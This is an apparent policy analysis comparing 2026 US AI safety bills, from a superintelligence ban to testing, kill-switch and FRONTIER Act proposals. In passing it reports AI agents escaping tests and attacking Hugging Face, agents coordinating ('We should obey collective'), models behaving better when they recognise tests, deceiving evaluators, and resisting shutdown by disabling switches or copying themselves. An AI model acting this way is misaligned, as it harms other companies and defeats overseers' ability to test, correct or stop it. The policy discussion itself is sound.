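Blackburn presented the bill, including in its title, as Trump's own policy. According to Mollenkamp, Trump had asked her to draft it. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had worked on the draft with the White House, which was about to publish its own plan. But when she released her draft, the White House gave The Daily Signal a noncommittal reply.

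Conservatives disagreed about whether the bill did what Trump wanted. Davis said it "puts that vision into action". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, called the bill an "onerous red-tape-heavy model" in *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) and said it contradicted Trump's order. Two weeks later, the group's *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) accused Blackburn of an "excessively timid and fearful view of technology". The two sides were describing different parts of the order, which asked for a national framework that would burden companies as little as possible. Blackburn's bill offers a national framework, but its duty of care, private lawsuits and end of Section 230 are hard to reconcile with a minimal burden on companies.

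Blackburn seems to have seen the gap herself. In June she said that Trump's plan would leave limited room for state regulation, according to an MLex headline in a newsletter by the consultancy FGS Global (2026). By mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) was reporting that Trump remained opposed to regulation. A Republican senator could still support a safety law, but could no longer easily present it as Trump's policy.

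Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee added to the time pressure. Her Senate term ran until January 2031, so if she won in November, she would leave the Senate early and have to hand the bill to someone else. The Washington Times (2026) noted in January that this might be her last year in Congress. She told the paper that she expected Congress to pass federal online protections before the end of 2026.

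In March the bill was still a discussion draft that Blackburn had not formally introduced. In April she told Mitchell that it was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". The most obvious committee for it was Commerce, which Cruz chaired. By September he was working on a different text with Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that people following the talks considered that text the only one with a chance before 2027. Like Blackburn's bill, it included a duty of care and preemption, but Stan described the duty as covering only catastrophic risks, which left out most of what Blackburn had campaigned for that year.

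## Bills to pause AI development

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, aims "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether", as Sanders put it in a post that Solender quoted in the week of Coxon's resignation. Blackburn's bill would instead let frontier developers keep working under new duties.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation did not inspire it. The release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied mainly on incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their tests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

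MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but he called it "forthcoming" in his press release, and the sponsors did not unveil the text until September 23. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which named only Casar and Sanders as sponsors. The House had already recessed until November.

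### What the Sanders–Casar bill would stop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

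The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition after they announced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. Several models already on the market arguably met that description. The narrower definition, which requires a system to beat people in most domains, is harder to meet, although someone would still have to decide whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

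The bill's pause would apply to advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that threshold by March 2023, and Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold ten times higher. The pause would therefore cover even systems trained with far less computing power than the leading models of 2026, and would stop some companies that were not in the race Coxon described.

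The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reported that any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call added that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it.

Ending the pause when the department is "fully staffed" would give the president a lot of control over how long it lasted. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. The pause could last for years if a president neglected the department or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but it would let companies resume work before any rules existed.

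The department would look for breaches by monitoring frontier systems at every stage, from development to use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Federal prosecutors would presumably have to work without much of this expertise during the pause, while the department was still hiring.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, software developer Ganglani (2026) describes this as a court order dissolving the business.

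### The earlier bill on data centers

Sanders had already tried to slow AI development by restricting data centers. On March 25, 2026, he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in the Senate, and it went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the proposal with him and planned to introduce a House version, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

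This bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes) that have liquid cooling or supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring the government to review and approve AI products before their release. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Sanders pursued the goal of sharing wealth separately in June with a bill for a public fund financed by a tax on AI companies' stock. Under these laws, new data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities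 could reject them.

In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor reported that the sponsors wanted the pause to allow time for strong federal guardrails. The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium go much further, so even an excellent AI safety law would leave it in place if Congress had done nothing about jobs. A law that met every condition would still have to end the moratorium expressly. The bill sets no time limit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

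To check compliance, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. The secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill creates no fine or prison term of its own.

Press reports of a pause until federal oversight exists refer to the Sanders–Casar bill, because a new department would end that bill's pause. The data center moratorium would last until Congress acts. MeriTalk made the two measures sound alike when it wrote that the Sanders–Casar pause would last until Congress established safety rules.

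### What each bill would do to a training run

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips in a finished data center. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so together they perform 4 × 10^19. The company is about to start a 145-day training run, which would take about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the Sanders–Casar threshold. The run would cross that threshold after 250,000 seconds, slightly less than three days.

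Under the data center bill, the company could still train, release and sell this model. But it could not upgrade the building with newer chips, and it would have to stop work on a half-finished second site. The bill would mainly affect the models the company hoped to train a year or two later.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not start the training run. It could use the same chips for a run below 10^25 operations if the resulting model had no banned abilities. It could apparently keep selling its older models, because the sponsors describe a pause on development. Once the department had opened and issued its rules, the company would submit a plan, get a charter, train the model under supervision and apply for permission to release it.

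If the finished model could help someone design a biological weapon, the department could supervise the removal of that ability. If the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction, and the company and the people responsible could face the bill's penalties. The threat of prison would give developers a strong reason to avoid building anything close to superintelligence, but also a reason not to examine their models too closely, so the department would need to run its own tests.

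Each bill would cover a gap in the other. If only training were paused, companies could keep buying chips and start a much larger run the day the pause ended. They could also keep training on the hardware they already had if the only restriction were a halt to construction.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders told reporters on September 23 that if the companies' leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This is his main argument, and it does not depend on how likely extinction is. His office's release pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July, when one of them wrote, "We should obey collective." A company that can take that long to notice is poorly placed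 to supervise more capable agents.

The sponsors also quoted the companies' promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the release, none had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. But Anthropic had dropped its pledge because it feared less cautious rivals, and a law binding all American developers would weaken that excuse.

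Casar called AI "less regulated than the average food truck" and said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. These comparisons support requiring approval before release better than they support pausing development, since drug companies need permission to sell a medicine but not to work on one in the laboratory. The best reply is that AI can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

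Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down but not stop. Sanders thought the industry was heading for disaster and slowing down was not enough, so he wanted it to "hit the brakes". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted two AI company employees who agreed with Sanders, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

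Some people who shared the sponsors' fears did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Cappelletti also cited a poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, which found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern might help the data center bill. But the poll does not measure support for a pause, and it is weak evidence of support for stopping the training of new models, because a person can dislike a nearby data center and still want better AI.

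### Would China continue?

The most common objection is that China would not stop. When Sanders called for a moratorium in late 2025, a commentator at the conservative site Hot Air (2025) wrote that "a moratorium for democracy just gives the autocrats a chance to race ahead." Johnson said much the same in September 2026, and Trump told the United Nations that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

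In response, Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was a staunch conservative but understood that he had to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiate a nuclear treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would make agreements against superintelligence a goal of American foreign policy. There is some interest on the Chinese side too, at least among scholars, who do not set Beijing's policy. Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to an event, where one of them said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough and that the world was not ready for it, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology.

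Neither bill requires a treaty first, and the evidence in the data center bill weakens the case for acting before other countries do. Its findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei as in favor of trying to slow down on a similar condition. The bill, however, would stop construction only in the United States.

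The bill tries to slow other countries by banning exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would keep American chips out of Chinese data centers, but it would not affect chips that China makes itself or already owns. It would also cut off most American allies, since few of them are likely to have comparable laws on union jobs and electricity bills.

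A better reply to the China objection starts from the sponsors' premise that nobody can control a superintelligence. If that is true, the country that builds one first gains nothing, and the United States gives up little by promising not to build one. This reply defends the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill much better than the temporary pause. Many systems above 10^25 operations are useful and controllable enough to bring real military and economic advantages, and China could gain ground in those while American companies waited.

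A verified agreement would answer the objection for both parts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, and its members would verify one another's compliance. The proposal says that governments will not adopt it "tomorrow". In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

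### Drawing the line

Ganglani objected that companies would not know what the law forbade. He argued that a narrow model that could design a pathogen might count as a superintelligence because it could cause a catastrophe. That is probably wrong on Stan's account of the text, since the system would have to be able to both plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But another provision of the bill could easily cover such a model.

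That provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar described a ban on systems that display them, but Stan reported that the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because existing models sometimes deceive people in safety tests, so a strict ban could outlaw products already on sale. Ganglani noted that self-improvement comes in degrees, and that even software that automatically searches for better training settings is a weak form of it.

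Vague wording is a bigger problem in this bill than in Blackburn's, because people could go to prison for violating it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give fair notice of what it forbids. The sponsors could fix much of the problem by having the department publish specific tests and reserving prison for people who knowingly ignored the results.

The computing threshold is clearer because a company can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the threshold soon afterward. Companies can also improve a finished model by letting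 it reason for longer, which doesn't add to its training total.

The Sanders–Casar bill partly addresses this, because its ban on superintelligence applies however little computing a system used. Breaches would still be difficult to detect. About 2,900 of the chips in the example could complete 10^25 operations in 100 days, and smaller runs would be even easier to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. That would address more of the problem, but governments would have to police what scientists study, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. The data center bill is weaker here because it would not stop developers from running better algorithms on existing machines.

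A pause could also delay useful discoveries. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there are other ways to solve the world's problems, and likens relying on such AI to jumping off a cliff to cure altitude sickness. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". But the bill's threshold is based on the number of operations, regardless of their purpose, so work on a large enough model built only for medical research would also have to stop. An exemption for specialized scientific models would preserve most of the medical benefits, though the sponsors also fear that AI could lead to new biological weapons.

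## Bills to require testing and shutdown controls

Three other bills would let companies keep training frontier models but give the federal government ways to have them tested or shut down. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced one in September 2025. House members introduced the other two on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. All three bills predate Coxon's thread, but their main sponsors were all promoting them again within a week of it.

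### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing program in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part, starting when they took steps to begin the training run. On request, they would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the system behaves.

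Testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers a loss of human control, a threat to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labor markets. Laboratory tests cannot show how a model would affect wages, though they can show whether it is able to break into a power company's network.

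The bill would bar developers from releasing a system unless they joined the testing program and supplied what the department requested. Breaking either rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. If a developer complied, the government could not block its model, even if the model did badly in the tests. The bill does not require testing to finish before release, although the department might argue that a company that releases a model before testing ends is not participating in the program.

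The sponsors designed the program to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licenses. The program would also have to prepare options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first was a reasonable plan in 2025, but by September 2026 it looked slow. Even if the bill had become law that month, the recommendation might not have arrived until September 2027, and Congress would then have had to pass a second law.

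Hawley and Blumenthal sounded more urgent in their letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, which Solender reported on September 15, 2026. They wrote that the recent agent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The attacks support their demand for outside tests. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the bill restricts only releasing a system outside the company. Under the bill, the Energy Department could have demanded to examine the models beforehand but could not have stopped the evaluation.

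The department might also lack the staff for this work. It would have 90 days to set up the program, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that the bill provides no new funding. The national laboratories have staff with security clearances, but the government's main group of AI testers works at the Commerce Department. This is a serious weakness in the bill as written, but not in government testing in general. So few companies train models above the threshold that a small, well-paid team could cover them if Congress funded it.

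Coxon described models that recognize a test and may behave better than they otherwise would, a problem that more staff would not solve. It mostly undermines tests of what a model chooses to do. Tests of what a model can do are harder to fake, because the model would have to fail on purpose, and testers who have its weights can often bring out a hidden skill by training it further on similar tasks. The power to demand weights is therefore the bill's best remedy. The bill also calls for "blind model evaluations" but does not define them.

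Blackburn, whose own draft law also includes testing by the Energy Department, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her position as a subcommittee chair on the Commerce Committee might get the bill considered there, but industry opposition could still stop it. Six months later, the sponsors were still asking for a vote.

### The kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals mainly with models already in use. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market cloud prices, if the company offers access to them online and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from running and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write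 the detailed rules and consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving essential services to an older version.

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill, but the attack was not their original reason for writing it. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

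In an op-ed, Lieu based his case on the Commerce Department's order of June 12, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. He wrote that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". Several Democratic senators made a related complaint in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office published, called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it encouraged customers to switch to Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Both complaints are good arguments for settling the procedure before the next emergency, even for people who think the June order was justified.

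The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model would cause such an incident if it sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in economic damage would also count. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

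These incidents count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The exemption makes sense because a company should not risk a shutdown for discovering a problem in its own laboratory. But OpenAI could have used it to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not an incident, since the agents were taking a test. Homeland Security could have replied that the agents had left the "controlled environment" required by the bill's definition of red-teaming. A judge might have had to settle the question during an emergency. The sponsors could avoid this dispute by counting anything a model does to computers outside the test.

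Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised the more basic question of whether a switch would work. Capable models can resist being turned off by hiding their motives, disabling the switch or copying themselves across the internet, and researchers have caught models trying all three. Companies can guard against the first two by putting the control where the model cannot reach it, such as a switch that cuts power to the data center. A copy on somebody else's computers is much harder to deal with, because the company cannot switch those computers off.

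The bill addresses the risk of a model copying itself only before a copy escapes. A model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights outside a test would count as an incident, so Homeland Security could order a shutdown at that point. However, the company would have 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, and a model could copy itself in far less time. A deadline of a day or two would make more sense for this kind of incident.

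Openly released models are a bigger gap. A company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and the bill exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Lieu seemed to have closed models in mind. In a CNBC interview that his office posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models", which suit a kill switch because companies keep them on computers they control. For open models, the useful time to act is before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as a deployment, but it could not stop a developer that had cooperated from releasing a dangerous model.

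### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a separate bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as rules for frontier AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, as did House Democrats' AI commission.

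Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with the same four colleagues who had supported the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office said they had developed it "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework". It is best understood as a revised version of the draft's rules for frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

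The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on the model by the time of release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of them. "Large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following it.

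An audit of this kind is of little use if the framework is weak, so the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed private verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were good enough.

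Private verifiers would reduce the government's need for staff, but companies would choose and pay their own examiners. Banks had the same arrangement with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill has better safeguards than that arrangement did. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and send its reports to the government and the company at the same time. It could lose its license if it approved a model that later proved too dangerous. However, the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, giving them one less reason to be careful.

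Verification could also take about 18 months to start, plus the time the Commerce Department needed to approve a license applicant. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing companies would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier.

Verifiers would have to use judgment to apply the bill's standard, under which a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and the bill provides no method for doing so. Honest verifiers with different views of AI could easily disagree about the same model. The Commerce Department could reduce this disagreement by publishing limits for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

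The bill's most important provision would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

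Because orders under the FRONTIER Act could cover internal use, they could apply to an evaluation like OpenAI's in July, which the deployment ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could not. But to issue an order in July, officials would have had to know about the danger in advance and expect much more damage than the attack on Hugging Face seems to have done. The orders would extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, and would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, so the FRONTIER Act does not solve the problem of open models either.

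Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the June order against Anthropic rested mainly on such a risk, as Lieu's account suggests, the administration could not use export controls to issue such an order again. This seems a fair exchange, because the commerce secretary could still act without notice in an emergency but would have to give reasons, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and eventually defend a final order in court.

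The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought the bill was better than the June draft but still objected to parts of it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee who knew that a company was ignoring its safety framework might have nothing to report until an incident occurred. The omission is odd because much of September's debate began with warnings from current and former AI company employees.

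### The price of preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover these subjects. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. The new version seems to cover fewer subjects but has no end date.

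In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal safety reports and sue companies for breaking many of the bill's rules. The largest developers would also face stricter duties than under California's law, which does not provide for federally licensed verifiers or emergency orders. One strong federal law for those companies would probably protect the public better than several weaker state laws.

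However, the bill's preemption of state law covers every AI developer, while its duty to publish a safety framework covers only large ones. A company that had trained a very powerful model for $900 million would therefore have no federal duty to publish a framework, and no state could impose one. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train, more of them would fall outside the federal rules, and states could not impose those rules themselves.

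The bill could also leave a gap in regulation. Preemption would apply as soon as it became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. The sponsors would have to decide whether "new" obligations include those in existing state laws. If they do, California could not enforce parts of its law in the meantime. If the word covers only future laws, California's law would stay in force and companies would not get the single set of rules they want.

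In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The letter was about the Senate's negotiations, but its warning also applies to the House bill. Preemption is acceptable in exchange for a law that can stop a dangerous model, but it should begin only when the federal duties do and should cover only the developers that have those duties.

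### The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiations

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating their own bill that September but had not reached agreement. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the work to Gold or on X within two days of Coxon's resignation. Klobuchar spoke of risks from AI in general, while Cruz mentioned "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Neither description covers hacking, the one serious danger that AI agents had already demonstrated.

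*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report based on information from a Senate aide and a lobbyist, gives the most detailed account. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Negotiators were also discussing whether to let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in court, and whether to override state laws on some AI risks.

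Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could set guardrails against the most consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. His support mattered because, as majority leader, he largely decides what reaches the Senate floor. OpenAI also wanted mandatory national requirements, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection". That advice is reasonable for technical details but less so for preemption, because a hurried compromise could leave the country with fewer protections than before.

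The talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the negotiators did not "have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had also given input on the text. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she later unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks.

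### One model under each proposal

The table sets out the main differences between the three bills and the proposal under negotiation in mid-September.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from such systems | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger developers | Not settled |
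| **Tester** | Energy Department | None | Company, private auditors and licensed verifiers | Company and government auditors |
| **Power to block** | Only if the developer does not take part | Shutdown order after an incident | Emergency order before or after release | Under discussion, with a role for federal courts |
| **Penalty** | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Usually up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for breaking an emergency order | Not reported |
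| **State AI safety laws** | No override | No override | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Would override some laws |

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. On the same chips as in the earlier example, the run would take about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $420 million at an assumed cloud price of $2 an hour, so the model is large enough for all three bills. The company earns $8 billion a year from similar models and has spent $30 billion on AI development in three years. Its own tests show that the new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without help.

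Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could have begun working with the company before the training run. The department could obtain the weights, confirm the hacking ability and recommend safeguards, but the company could then release the model anyway. If the company withheld the weights and released the model, it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine alone would not deter a company that takes in about $22 million a day, though the bill sets no maximum.

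The kill switch bill would require the company to be able to shut the model down, but the government could not act on the hacking ability alone. If a customer asked the model to check its own network for flaws and the model also broke into a hospital's network, Homeland Security could order the company to disable the model's hacking functions or shut it down, because nobody intended the break-in. The case would be less clear if a criminal had told the model to attack the hospital, because the model would have been pursuing its operator's goal. If that attack did less than $100 million in damage and killed fewer than ten people, it might not count as an incident.

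Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's verifier could see the internal test results. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the release or restrict it to certain users, such as security firms that would use the model to find and fix flaws. Such a restriction would probably be the best outcome, since the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. But if the verifier decided that the company's safeguards were adequate, or that the risk was real but not imminent, the company could publish its report and release the model.

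The Senate negotiators' proposal might lead to a similar result, with government auditors instead of the private verifier. The company would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a court might have to decide whether the government could block the release.

Congress could combine the bills, since early government tests would give the commerce secretary better evidence for an emergency order. But the two House bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would bar officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to the act's section on emergency orders. The kill switch bill does not refer to it. If both passed unchanged, a company could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was invalid whenever the department justified it by the danger of another attack.

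## President Trump's posts of September 2026

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On September 14, he signaled his opposition in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

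Trump's posts came six days after Coxon's thread and two days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave Amodei's two reasons: AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company as a swarm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and, without guardrails, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage.

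This forecast is much narrower than Coxon's warning about extinction, and anyone will be able to check it by September 2027. It is still a large extrapolation, because the July agents broke into one company and the internet has tens of thousands of networks with different owners and defenses. Nobody has a good basis for estimating how likely an event is when it has never happened.

Amodei was already asking for government action before Coxon resigned. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

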